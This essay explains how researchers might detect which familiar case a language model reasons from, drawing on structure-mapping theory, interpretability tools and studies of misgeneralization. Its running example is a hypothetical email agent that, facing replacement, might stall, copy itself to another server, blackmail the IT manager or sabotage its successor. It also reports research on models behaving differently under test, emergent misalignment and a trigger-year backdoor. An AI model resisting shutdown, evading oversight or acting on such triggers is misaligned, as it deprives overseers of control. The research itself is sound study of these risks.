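# Detecting Which Familiar Case a Language Model Reasons From in a New Situation

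## What it means for a model to reason from a familiar case

Analogy is reasoning from one particular case to another. For example, a person facing an unfamiliar problem recalls a familiar one and applies what they learned from it. Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, may do something similar in situations that their training did not cover. If they do, the familiar case could help explain why a model behaves well in one new situation and badly in another. Interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained networks, offers tools for identifying that case, though it is hard to define what identifying it would mean.

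An AI agent might manage a company's email, where it sorts the inbox, answers routine questions and can send messages without asking anyone. One afternoon it opens a note from the IT manager saying that a newer system will take over that evening and that the manager will then switch the current one off. The agent's training included nothing like this situation.

If the agent treats the news as a staff handover, it clears the urgent replies and writes notes for its successor. If it treats the news as a scene from a film about a rebellious machine, it may stall, copy itself to another server, or search the manager's mail for something embarrassing. If it treats the news as a test, it may do whatever an examiner would want to see, or decide that no real person can be harmed. Anthropic has run tests much like this example. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) suspect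 that models which resorted to blackmail in those tests treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story.

The study of human analogy supplies the vocabulary. The new situation is the *target*, and the familiar case from which the conclusions come is the *source*. A *mapping* is the set of correspondences between parts of the source and parts of the target. Two sources can give the same target quite different mappings:

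| The email agent's situation | Staff handover | Film about a rebellious machine |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | The departing employee | The machine |
| The newer system | The successor | The safer model built to replace it |
| The IT manager | The line manager | The engineer at the off switch |
| Access to the mailbox | Keys to return | Control of the ship's doors |
| This evening | The last day at work | The countdown |

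A departing employee normally briefs the successor, and the mapping suggests that the agent should brief the newer system. A fact about the source carried over to the target in this way is a *candidate inference*. The match depends on the relations among the parts (who replaces whom, who decides), since an email program and an office worker look nothing alike. This kind of matching is called *structural alignment*, and it is the central idea of the psychologist Dedre Gentner's structure-mapping theory. *The Curious Case of Analogies* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with two stories that have the same structure but share hardly any words. In one, someone misses a train but meets a dear friend, and in the other, someone gets injured but comes back stronger.

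In those experiments, the prompt contained the source story, and the model had to pick the story that matched it. The email agent's prompt contains only the target, so any source has to come from what the model learned in training, and it isn't named in the text.

"This is a test" is a looser kind of reading, called a *frame*, which can change what the agent does without matching the IT manager to anyone in particular. It is much easier to show that a network distinguishes tests from ordinary use than to show that it has matched a mailbox to a set of office keys. The agent might also use no source at all and simply apply a general rule, such as "follow the IT manager's instructions", or it might blend several half-relevant cases. A method that always names a source would miss these possibilities.

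### Inside a language model

A language model works on tokens, chunks of text about the size of a short word. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. An agent acts by generating text in the same way. For example, the model produces a line in a fixed format, and ordinary software reads the line and sends an email.

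Between input and output lie the layers, processing steps stacked one after another. Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model, has 32. At each layer the network holds a long list of numbers for each token, and that list is the token's *activation* at that layer. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, lay out in their survey of the field, each layer adds its results to the running list instead of replacing it:

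activation after the layer = activation before it + attention output + MLP output

The attention output comes from a set of attention heads, which move information between tokens. At the words "switch it off", a head can bring in information about the agent from several lines earlier. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then processes the information at each token separately, often retrieving stored facts. Because the contributions are added together, researchers can examine what one component contributed, or change the list halfway through a run and see how the output changes.

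The model's weights, billions of adjustable numbers, determine all of these computations. Pretraining sets the weights by training the network to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, which includes both advice on leaving a job gracefully and science fiction about computers that refuse to shut down. Fine-tuning then adjusts them on a much smaller set of examples, such as sample conversations between a user and a helpful assistant. After training, the weights stay fixed, but the network computes new activations for each prompt. Evidence of a source could therefore exist in two places, the texts that shaped the weights and the activations produced when the agent processes the IT manager's note.

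### Three meanings of "relies on"

Suppose the email agent writes careful notes for its successor, and an observer concludes that it relied on the case of a staff handover. The observer could be making any of three claims. A claim about *presence* is that the activations contain a pattern that distinguishes a handover reading from a film reading. A claim about *use* is that this pattern helped to produce the notes, so the agent would have acted differently without it. A claim about *origin* is that training on texts about handovers gave the model this behavior, and a model trained without them would have done something else.

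None of these implies another. The word "successor" might produce a handover pattern that has no effect on what the agent does next. A pattern with a large effect might go unnoticed because nobody thought to look for it. The habit of leaving tidy notes might come from software documentation rather than from an office handover.

Researchers usually test whether information about a case is present in a model's activations with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read a property from them. They could collect activations from many prompts about handovers and many about rebellious machines, train the probe to tell the two apart, and apply it to the email agent's activations. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but according to Barez and colleagues, a probe alone cannot show that "the model uses" it.

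Researchers can use a *sparse autoencoder* without choosing categories in advance. It is a second network, trained to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary that may hold more than 100,000. Training penalizes it for using many directions at once. Researchers then label each direction, or *feature*, based on the texts that activate it most, so the labels are interpretations.

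Testing whether a model uses a representation requires intervening on its activations. In *activation patching*, researchers run the model on two prompts, copy activations from one run into the other at a chosen layer and token, and check whether the output changes. If activations from an explicit handover prompt made a stalling agent start writing notes, that would be evidence that those activations carry information the agent acts on.

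*Steering* adds a vector *v* to the activation *h* while the model runs, changing it to *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength. Researchers often compute *v* by subtracting the average activation on one set of prompts from the average on a contrasting set. If steering changes the model's behavior, the direction has causal influence, although the vector may also encode properties other than the one it was meant to isolate.

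Tracing a model's reasoning to its origin requires comparing training texts. One tool for this is the influence function, which estimates how the model's output would change if a training text had more weight in training.

### Where the answers differ

A model's activations can contain information that the model barely uses, even about simple properties. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) ranks the same sparse autoencoder features twice, by how much they matter to a probe and by how strongly a small change in them shifts the model's choice between "true" and "false". Many features that rank high for the probe seem to reflect information without much influence on that choice. There is a similar gap for relations, which analogies depend on. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), a probe-like method often recovered the link between a concept and its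 parent category from the activations of Qwen3 14B, but the directions it found only weakly affected the words the model predicted.

The test frame is closer to the email agent's situation. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair announcing a real user and the other an AI evaluator. They then applied it to benchmark questions and ordinary user chats. In all six models, the probe told the two apart with a score above 0.7 at the best layer, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. That score is moderate, and benchmark questions also differ from chats in style. The models almost never mentioned being under test. A second model, acting as judge, found no sign of it in at least 93.9% of each model's answers, and the probe's score on a prompt was almost useless for predicting which answers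 would mention it. But steering four of the models toward the evaluation side of the same direction did affect what they wrote, raising the judge's average rating for such signs by between 0.2 and 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3.

*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes an Anthropic analysis in which a model misbehaved more once researchers suppressed activations related to test awareness. This suggests that the model had behaved well because it took the situation for a test, but Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) give a reason for caution in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*. They identified the 5,000 neurons (single numbers inside the MLPs) whose activity differed most between sentences in which a model remarked on being tested and the rest of its reasoning. Holding those neurons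 at their average level for the rest of the reasoning nearly eliminated the remarks, but it also made the model QwQ-32B refuse harmful requests less often.

The lost remarks accounted for only 4–10% of that drop. About half of the drop disappeared when Feng and colleagues repeated the intervention but preserved the neurons' contribution along a direction that promotes refusal. The same neurons therefore carried test awareness and also promoted refusal. If an experimenter suppressed "this is a test" in the email agent and it then resorted to blackmail, the experimenter could not yet conclude that the test frame had been preventing the blackmail, because the intervention might have directly weakened the agent's reluctance to do harm.

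*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) provides a case in which all three answers to what a model is relying on differ. It concerns emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly far outside that set. After fine-tuning on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, four models gave misaligned answers to 17–35% of open-ended questions on unrelated matters.

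A test for presence would look for sparse autoencoder features that were more active after harmful fine-tuning than after harmless fine-tuning on the same subject. Most of the features that shifted furthest concerned things like conversation structure and had no visible connection with harm. Vetter and colleagues picked out about 30 features per model with more suggestive labels and steered with each in a model that had received only the harmless fine-tuning. A fifth of them produced coherent misaligned answers. Steering with one feature, which responds to attempts to talk an assistant into an "evil" mode, produced such answers 62% of the time in the largest model, compared with 35% after harmful fine-tuning itself. How far a feature had shifted did not predict how well it produced misaligned answers when used for steering, so ranking features by presence gave a different list from ranking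 them by use.

The immediate trigger was bad advice on subjects like medicine. To find where the harmful features themselves might have come from, the researchers ranked a million web documents by how strongly each one activated those features. The documents near the top included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of domination and control, and sarcastic opinion pieces, which have little to do with medicine. This evidence is correlational, and the researchers used an open collection of documents in place of the models' undisclosed training data. The earlier paper *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) avoids this substitution, because its researchers could search their own model's pretraining data. The texts that most activated the model's "toxic persona" feature were quotations from morally questionable characters.

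Vetter and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning on the documents they had found would cause misalignment. After light cleanup, the human-written texts made at most 4.6% of answers misaligned, and at that level a third of the answers were incoherent. When a language model used the documents as seeds for new question-answer pairs, fine-tuning on those pairs produced up to 10.4% misaligned answers, with few incoherent ones. Fine-tuning the same model on pairs seeded from random documents produced 4.0%. Both the content and the form of the training data therefore mattered. The researchers suggest, as one interpretation, that fine-tuning attaches a villainous character already formed in pretraining to the assistant role rather than creating a new one.

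A character of this kind, or *persona*, still does not meet the strict definition of a source, because nobody has shown that these models matched the parts of a particular villain's story to the parts of the question they were asked.

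## How structure-mapping theory says a source is found and used

A villain's story can influence a model's answers even if no part of the story corresponds to any part of the question. To show that two situations do correspond, a researcher needs a definition of a match. Gentner (1983) gave a detailed one in the psychology paper *Structure-Mapping*, arguing that an analogy asserts that a structure of relations normally found in the source (Gentner's word is "base") also holds in the target. Counting shared properties doesn't test for this. A battery is like a reservoir because both store energy and release it to power something else, and the analogy is no better if both are also cylindrical.

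### Relations and systems of relations

Gentner describes each situation as a set of objects and statements about them. An *attribute* is a statement about a single object, such as YELLOW(sun). A *relation* connects two or more things, as in REVOLVES-AROUND(planet, sun). The things it connects may themselves be statements, which makes it a *higher-order relation*:

CAUSE[ATTRACTS(sun, planet), REVOLVES-AROUND(planet, sun)]

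The standard example is the physicist Ernest Rutherford's comparison of the atom to the solar system. The nucleus corresponds to the sun and the electron to a planet. People who understand the comparison drop the sun's attributes and keep relations, so they conclude that the electron revolves around the nucleus but not that the nucleus is yellow. They don't keep every relation, though. The sun is both more massive and hotter than a planet, but only the difference in mass carries over to the atom.

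Gentner explains this with the equations for the solar system:

F = G·m₁·m₂/R² = m₁·a₁ = m₂·a₂

Here F is the gravitational force, G a constant, R the distance between the sun and the planet, m₁ and m₂ their masses, and a₁ and a₂ their accelerations. Distance, attraction, mass and orbit all depend on one another. If the planet were the more massive body, the sun would revolve around it. Temperature does not appear in the equations. An equation of the same form holds for Rutherford's atom, with electric charges replacing the masses in the expression for the force. Gentner calls the preference for connected systems of relations over isolated ones the *systematicity principle*.

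The principle depends only on the form of the statements, not on which facts are useful. Suppose someone hears that "heat is like water" as an explanation of why a house cools in winter. They know that a vessel of water has a lid, and that puncturing the vessel causes the water to flow out. The second fact explains more, but the principle selects it because a CAUSE statement has other statements nested inside it. This preference can also lead to mistakes. *MAC/FAC* (Forbus, Gentner and Law, 1994) points out that an analogy with the solar system could wrongly suggest that gravity is the attractive force in the atom.

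Two constraints keep a mapping coherent. Under *one-to-one matching*, each item in the source corresponds to at most one item in the target, and vice versa. Under *parallel connectivity*, if two relations correspond, the things that fill the same roles in them must correspond too. In the 1983 paper, one-to-one matching appears only in a footnote, as typical of explanatory analogies. Later versions of the theory require both constraints. Gentner and Forbus (2025) give an example: "Fido chased Fluffy. Likewise, Fluffy chased Squeaky." Matching the two chases pairs Fido with Fluffy and Fluffy with Squeaky, so the Fluffy in the first sentence can't also be paired with the Fluffy in the second, although the two are identical.

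People seem to respect these constraints even when they disagree about the mapping. Forbus and colleagues describe a 1992 study in which Spellman and Holyoak asked people to work out the analogy between the Gulf War and World War II, taking Saddam Hussein to be Hitler. Some matched President Bush to Churchill and the United States to wartime Britain, while others matched Bush to Roosevelt and the United States to itself during World War II. Everyone had the same source and target, so identifying a reasoner's source may not be enough to tell which conclusions the reasoner will draw from it.

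### The Structure-Mapping Engine

Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner (1989), in *The Structure-Mapping Engine*, turned the theory into a program. The program takes two written descriptions and produces a set of mappings, each with a score and a list of candidate inferences.

One example compares water flow with heat flow. In the source, water flows through a pipe from a beaker to a vial because the pressure in the beaker is greater. The beaker is also wider than the vial. In the target, heat flows along a metal bar from coffee to an ice cube, and the coffee has the higher temperature. The target description doesn't include a cause for the flow.

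The program begins with *local matches*. It pairs statements that use the same relation, then pairs the things that fill the same roles in them. Quantities such as pressure and temperature can match each other if they appear in a matching relation. Matches can contradict each other at this stage. "Hotter than the ice cube" pairs with both "at higher pressure than the vial" and "wider than the vial". Water pairs with heat, because both flow, and also with coffee, because both are liquids and the program was running in a mode that also matches attributes. The program finds 14 local matches in total.

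The next step is *merging*, in which the program combines local matches into the largest sets that break neither constraint. It discards any match between statements whose parts do not match. Three mappings remain in this example. One pairs pressure with temperature and water with heat, another pairs diameter with temperature, and the third pairs only water with coffee.

The scoring rules favor connected structure. A match between two statements with the same relation receives 0.5, and each match passes 80% of its score down to the matches between its parts. Matches between objects deep inside a large shared structure therefore receive support from all the matches above them. The scores add up to 6.99 for the mapping based on pressure, 3.94 for the one based on diameter, and 2.44 for the one based on water and coffee.

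In the last step, the program produces *candidate inferences*. It takes statements in the source that connect to the matched structure but have no counterpart in the target, and rewrites them with the target's objects. The best mapping produces one inference, which is that the temperature difference causes the heat to flow. This is correct, but the program cannot verify it. Falkenhainer and colleagues call such an inference a surmise and leave the testing to other programs.

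### Scoring the email agent's two sources

The same procedure works on the email agent from the previous section, which the IT manager plans to replace that evening. These invented descriptions cover events that someone has announced as well as events that have happened. Lower-case words in a CAUSE statement stand for events listed higher in the same column.

| Email agent (target) | Staff handover | Film about a rebellious machine |
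|---|---|---|
| REPLACE(newer system, agent) | REPLACE(successor, employee) | REPLACE(safer model, machine) |
| SHUT-DOWN(IT manager, agent) | RELEASE(line manager, employee) | SHUT-DOWN(engineer, machine) |
| CAUSE[replacement, shutdown] | CAUSE[replacement, release] | CAUSE[replacement, shutdown] |
| CONTROL(agent, mailbox) | CONTROL(employee, keys) | CONTROL(machine, doors) |
| | CAUSE[replacement, BRIEF(employee, successor)] | CAUSE[replacement, SABOTAGE(machine, safer model)] |
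| | CAUSE[release, RETURN(employee, keys)] | CAUSE[shutdown, LOCK(machine, doors)] |

Forbus and colleagues give a simple version of the scoring rule, in which a match adds a share of its score to each match below it, up to a maximum of 1:

new score of the part = min(old score of the part + 0.8 × score of the whole, 1)

In the film, the match between the two CAUSE statements starts at 0.5. It passes 0.4 each to the replacement and shutdown matches, raising them from 0.5 to 0.9. Each of those then passes 0.72 to the pairings of the characters involved. The pairing of the agent with the machine gets support from three relations and reaches the maximum score.

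The handover does worse. SHUT-DOWN and RELEASE are different relations, so they don't match, and the CAUSE statements that contain them can't match either. The IT manager ends up with no counterpart at all. These are the scores, all of them invented in the sense that they follow from the invented descriptions:

| Part of the target | Film | Handover | Handover, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
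| Replacement | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Shutdown | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Control of the mailbox | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Agent | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Newer system | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| IT manager | 0.72 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Mailbox | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| **Total** | **5.64** | **2.60** | **5.64** |

The last column replaces both SHUT-DOWN and RELEASE with a more general relation, END-ROLE. The theory allows this. For example, Forbus and colleagues note that "bestow" and "bequeath" match once a reasoner has reduced both to something like "give".

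Each source licenses its own inferences:

- From the film, the agent should sabotage the newer system and lock the mailbox.
- From the handover as first worded, the agent should brief the newer system. The program would also infer that somebody releases the agent, with a placeholder for the unmatched line manager.
- From the reworded handover, the agent should brief the newer system and give back its access to the mailbox.

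After the rewording, the two sources fit equally well and support opposite actions. A high score shows that a source *could* support a set of conclusions about the target, but not which source a particular agent used. In this case, changing one word more than doubled the score.

### Who writes the descriptions?

The cognitive scientists Douglas Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell, with several colleagues, based an objection on this kind of sensitivity. They argue that the Structure-Mapping Engine starts after most of the work is done, because a person has already decided that the pressure matters, that the color of the pipe doesn't, and that "flow" describes what happens in both situations. Once the two descriptions use matching vocabulary, finding the correspondence is the easy part. People facing a new situation have to work out how to describe it, and what they compare it with affects the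 description.

Mitchell and Hofstadter's program Copycat was an attempt to model both processes together. It solves letter-string puzzles such as "If *abc* changes to *abd*, what should *iijjkk* change to?" A literal answer changes only the last letter and gives *iijjkl*. Most people see three pairs and answer *iijjll*. Copycat receives only the letters, and many small, partly random processes propose groups and correspondences at the same time. A promising correspondence can lead it to regroup the letters, so its description of the problem can change as it searches for an answer.

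Defenders of structure-mapping have a partial reply. According to Gentner and Forbus, researchers wrote most of the engine's early inputs by hand, but over the past two decades most inputs have come from other systems, including language and vision programs. One such system, CogSketch, computes its own descriptions of drawings, such as which shape is above or inside another. A model combining CogSketch with the engine scored at the 61st percentile on Raven's matrices, a widely used test of human reasoning with visual patterns, without anyone tailoring the descriptions to each answer. The engine can also revise a description that almost matches, as in the move to END-ROLE.

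The reply shows that the matching procedure works without hand-written inputs, but designers still choose the vocabulary CogSketch uses to describe a drawing. Copycat has the same limitation, since Mitchell and Hofstadter gave it concepts such as "successor" and "group".

With a language model, the objection applies mainly to the researcher. Nobody gives the model a list of predicates along with the IT manager's note. Any description the model forms of the handover is spread over its activations, so a researcher who writes the handover out in predicates is guessing at that description. If the researcher's descriptions of two situations align well, that is evidence about those descriptions rather than the model's. Researchers have since computed alignment scores from language models' activations, which avoids part of this problem when both situations are in the prompt. Gentner and Forbus consider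 it an open question whether generative AI can do analogical processing without help from a system of explicit symbols.

### Finding a source is a separate problem

The engine compares two descriptions it is given, but a person facing a new problem must first find the source. People are often bad at this even when they are good at mapping.

In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) gave students a puzzle about a doctor whose patient has an inoperable stomach tumor. Strong rays would destroy the tumor but also the healthy tissue on the way to it, while weak rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumor from different directions at once. Before seeing the puzzle, some students read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines on the roads will explode under a large force, so the general splits the army into small groups that converge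 on the fortress along different roads.

When students had the story in front of them and knew it might help, 76% found the converging-rays solution, compared with 8% of students who read no story. The rate was 49% for students who read a different story, in which the general divides the army in the same way but does so to stage an impressive parade. That story contained the same solution, but the general's problem was less similar to the doctor's.

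In a later experiment, students memorized the fortress story along with two irrelevant stories and then received the tumor puzzle. The puzzle was solved by 11 of the 12 students who were told that one of the stories might be useful, but by only 3 of the 15 who weren't. Both groups remembered the fortress story equally well, recalling on average 32 to 34 of its 43 statements. The hint didn't identify the relevant story or explain how it corresponded to the puzzle, so most students could do the mapping themselves once they knew that a story might help.

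The groups were small, and the gap narrowed when Gick and Holyoak removed the irrelevant stories. Without them, 41% of students in one condition and 35% in another solved the puzzle after the story but before any hint. Still, the overall pattern held up in experiments of this type. In the summary by Pedone et al. (2001), about 10% of participants succeed with no story, about 30% succeed with a very dissimilar story and no hint, and roughly another 50% succeed after a hint.

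The students' own accounts did not reliably show what they had used. In the memory experiment, three students succeeded without a hint, but two of them gave only partial solutions and said they hadn't considered using the stories. Three students in that group said they had used the fortress story and found it "very helpful", but only one of them solved the puzzle. One of the other two had taken little from the story beyond the idea of attacking a problem in an unusual way.

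Gentner had already suggested that distant analogies are hard to notice because they share only relations with the target. When a situation also shares objects with the target, people have many more ways to recall it. In experiments that measured the difference, participants read 32 stories, including one about a hawk called Karla. About a week later, they read new stories and wrote down any earlier story that came to mind. New stories with similar characters and events but a different causal plot reminded them of the original 53% of the time, compared with 12% for stories with the same causal plot but different characters. Yet participants rated the shared plots much higher when they judged how well conclusions would carry over from one story to the other, so most of the stories they recalled were ones they considered poor sources.

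MAC/FAC ("many are called but few are chosen"), the program that Forbus and colleagues built to explain these results, retrieves a source in two stages. The first stage reduces the target and every stored description to *content vectors*, which list how many times each predicate occurs. It then scores each stored description's similarity to the target by taking the dot product of their vectors. For example, the vectors for the solar system and the atom share ATTRACTS, CAUSE, GREATER, MASS and REVOLVE-AROUND, along with a count of objects. When both vectors are scaled to length 1, so that identical vectors would score 1, their score is about 0.69. The second stage runs the Structure-Mapping Engine on the best match and any others that score within 10% of it.

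A content vector doesn't record who does what to whom. REPLACE(newer system, agent) and REPLACE(agent, newer system) have the same vector, although they are opposite situations for the agent. The vector does include attributes, and story descriptions contain many of them. The hawk story, for example, lists antlered, hoofed and mammal among the deer's attributes. Two stories about animals can therefore score well regardless of what happens in them. The second stage would score a good analogy higher, but it only compares the stories that pass the first stage.

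In the invented descriptions of the email agent, the film's content vector scores 0.80 against the target and the handover's scores 0.67. MAC/FAC's first stage keeps only sources within 10% of the best score, which here means 0.72 or above, so it would discard the handover before comparing any structure. If END-ROLE replaces SHUT-DOWN and RELEASE, both sources score 0.80 and reach the second stage.

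In one simulation, Forbus and colleagues stored 36 stories and used the nine originals as targets. For each target, the program retrieved an average of 0.78 stories that were similar in every respect, 0.44 with only surface similarity, and 0.22 true analogies. People retrieve these three types in the same order of frequency. Several versions of each story competed for retrieval, which made the task harder than in an earlier simulation with 18 stories. But the program still had only a few dozen prepared descriptions to search, without the vast background knowledge that people have.

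Surface likeness does not always drive retrieval. Forbus and colleagues cite experiments in which experts, and people who had studied the original material intensively, retrieved more by relations. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, notes that other researchers later disputed the general claims about poor access and surface-based retrieval. It is unclear how far these findings apply to a language model, which has no separate store of cases to search. If surface likeness had a similar effect in a model, the email agent would be more likely to draw on texts about computers being shut down than on texts about people leaving jobs, even where the texts about jobs would be the better guide.

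### Four things a detector might find

Suppose that an interpretability method links the email agent's behavior to staff handovers. At least four different processes could produce that link.

The agent might rely on **one remembered case**, such as a particular film or a much-copied handover document. A specific case has details that don't belong in the target, like the sun's yellow color when the solar system is used to explain the atom, and the agent may carry some of them over. If the machine in a film waits until the crew is asleep, an agent that follows the film closely might delay its resistance until the office has closed. A general idea of rebellious machines would give it no reason to pick that moment.

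The model might instead use an **abstract schema**, a structure of roles without particular people or objects. Gentner's example is "the atom is a central force system". The parts still correspond (the nucleus is the central object), but there are no leftover details to discard. People can form schemas by comparing cases, and Gick and Holyoak (1983), in *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, predicted that forming one would make it easier to transfer a solution to a new problem. A model trained on thousands of texts about handovers might well have something like a schema. In that case no single training text would be the source, and a search for one could return many documents that each contributed very little.

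A **mixture of cases** is also possible. MAC/FAC returned an average of 1.6 stories per target in the simulation with 36 stories, and the program doesn't require the returned stories to agree. The email agent might write careful notes for its successor, as a departing employee would, and also copy itself to another server, as a machine in a film would. A classifier that has to choose between "handover" and "film" would miss one of these behaviors.

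The last possibility is a **direct association**, with no mapping. In the model's training data, words about replacement may often precede words about tidy notes, and the agent may simply have learned to produce the second after the first. The first stage of MAC/FAC is a simple model of how this could look from outside. It scores how closely two situations resemble each other without finding any correspondences between them. A probe that detects "handover" in the agent's activations might be responding to the same sort of resemblance.

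Reversing the roles would help to distinguish an association from a mapping. The IT manager could write nearly the same note but say that the agent is the newer system and will replace an older one that evening. An agent that maps the situation onto a handover would now have the successor's role, so we would expect it to ask for a briefing. An agent that only associates talk of replacement with writing notes would probably still write them. The reversal wouldn't distinguish a remembered case from a schema, because both assign roles.

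## How the choice of source shapes misgeneralization

Two familiar cases can call for the same behavior throughout training and opposite behavior afterward. Suppose the email agent's training consisted of routine correspondence. A conscientious employee would have answered that mail politely, and so would a film machine in the scenes before it rebels. The two would respond differently only to something like the IT manager's note. If the agent then competently sabotages its replacement, it has *misgeneralized*, meaning it acts skillfully in the new situation but follows a different rule or goal from the one its developers meant to teach.

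In 2022, Langosco and colleagues reported an early demonstration in CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. They trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then moved the coin. The agent often ran past it to the end of the level, still clearing the obstacles on the way. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in every training level, so the reward didn't favor either one.

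A language model can generalize differently across training runs even when the starting model and the training data are the same. Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025), in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to imitate different US presidents in response to different codes, then tested it on codes for presidents left out of the training data. Some training runs extended the pattern to these presidents and others failed, depending on the random seed. In the successful runs, accuracy jumped from chance to perfect during the second pass through the data. The training loss, which measures how badly a model fits its training examples, showed no matching jump, so the runs that had learned the general rule could not have been identified from the loss alone.

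Commercial models also carry trained habits into the wrong contexts. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) reports an automated search for such cases in several models from late 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave an out-of-place rebuttal in 52% of the outputs the search produced, compared with 9% for Claude Opus 4.5. For out-of-place refusals, the figures were 100% and 1%. The search was designed to find failures, so ordinary users would see them much less often.

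One possible mechanism is that a model contains several *conditional policies*, ways of behaving that each depend on different cues. *Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift* argues that further training may change which policy the model expresses without changing the policies themselves. The paper builds such a mixture with supervised fine-tuning and finds that reinforcement learning then selects among the policies. On this view, good behavior on the training tasks might show only that those tasks contain the cues for a well-behaved policy.

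### Bird names and the Terminator

In one experiment, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on only 208 examples. Each prompt asked for the name of a bird species, and each answer was a name used in the 19th century but not today. After three passes through this data, the model behaved as if it were the 19th century even on subjects unrelated to birds. It gave the number of US states as 38 and cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

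Those two answers don't quite fit together, because the United States had 38 states from 1876 to 1889, when the telegraph was already decades old. Betley and colleagues say that what they call a 19th-century persona could be a collection of behaviors and characters with only the century in common. They do not mean a single coherent character by the term.

Other small datasets had similar effects. A model that learned to use the German names of cities now in Poland or Czechia behaved as if it were in Germany between the 1920s and the 1940s. A model that learned to name only Israeli dishes gave partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions.

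In the Terminator experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the model on benevolent goals matching those of the robot Arnold Schwarzenegger plays in *Terminator 2* and the later films. When a prompt gave the year as 1984, the model adopted malevolent goals instead. The training data never mentioned 1984, but the first film takes place that year, and in it Schwarzenegger plays a malevolent robot. The model must have made the connection from what it already knew about the films. Betley and colleagues repeated selected experiments on a range of open models, so a quirk of GPT-4.1 is an unlikely explanation.

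Political opinions can spread in the same way. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 dry economics questions with either right-leaning or left-leaning answers. When tested on 500 prompts on various topics, the models' answers shifted in the matching direction, even on subjects as far from economics as criminal justice and cultural taste. The training answers were factually defensible and passed moderation filters. The researchers do not know the mechanism, but the models seemed to take on specific personas that depended on details of the data, instead of simply becoming right-wing.

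### A Bayesian account

Betley and colleagues explain the bird experiment by treating fine-tuning as very approximate Bayesian inference about who is giving the answers:

posterior(persona) ∝ prior(persona) × likelihood(training data, given the persona)

The prior is how readily the original model would adopt a persona, and the likelihood is how probable the training answers would be under that persona. A helpful modern assistant would almost never give 208 archaic bird names in a row, so the data count heavily against that persona. Of the two remaining personas, one answers as if from the 19th century on every subject, and the other does so only when asked about birds and otherwise gives modern answers. The training answers are equally probable under both.

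Some invented numbers show what follows. Suppose the general persona has a prior of one in a million and the birds-only persona one in a billion, with the modern assistant taking the rest. Suppose also that the modern assistant gives an archaic name 1% of the time and the other two give one 50% of the time. Each training example then multiplies the odds of both 19th-century personas, relative to the modern assistant, by 50:

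| Training examples | Modern assistant | 19th century on every subject | 19th century for birds only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9999% | 0.0001% | 0.0000001% |
| 3 | 88.9% | 11.1% | 0.01% |
| 4 | 13.8% | 86.1% | 0.09% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 99.6% | 0.1% |

The change looks sudden, although the evidence accumulates at a constant rate. The general persona stays 1,000 times as probable as the birds-only one, no matter how many bird names follow. Only a different kind of training example can change that ratio, such as a modern answer to a question about another subject. If each such answer were ten times as probable under the birds-only persona as under the general one, three would make the two personas equally probable, and five would make the birds-only persona 100 times as probable as the general one.

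Extra training examples help only if the competing personas would answer them differently. Graham and colleagues found a political shift that persisted when the training data also included generic examples, perhaps because right-leaning and left-leaning assistants would answer most generic questions the same way.

The bird data fit the general persona and the narrow one equally well, so only the model's prior decides between them. Betley and colleagues suggest that GPT-4.1's pretraining included many texts with 19th-century speakers and none with a speaker who sounds 19th-century only when asked about birds. They also cite a 2025 study in which Turner and colleagues fine-tuned models on malicious medical advice. To fit the training data equally well, a model that behaved badly only in medicine needed a larger parameter norm (a measure of the overall size of the learned weights) than one whose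 bad behavior spread to other topics.

*Alignment Pretraining* provides more direct evidence that pretraining affects the prior. It pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of text about AI systems behaving well or badly. Adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced misaligned behavior from 45% to 9%, and the difference shrank but persisted after further training. The prior may be unstable, though. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) applied the same fine-tuning on insecure code to copies of a model saved at different points in pretraining. Some copies became more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the direction of the effect changed repeatedly.

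The account can be tested without fine-tuning. If examples act as evidence about a persona, putting them in the prompt should also shift the model. In *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B harmless biographical facts about Hitler, phrased as the model's own earlier answers. After about six facts it identified as Hitler half the time, and the rate rose along an S-shaped curve like the one in the invented example. The Terminator reversal also worked in the prompt. When the year was given as 1984, GPT-4.1 answered as the evil Terminator about 44% of the time after one example and between 70% and 79% of the time after more. The rate stayed between about 2% and 8% when the year was given as 1995.

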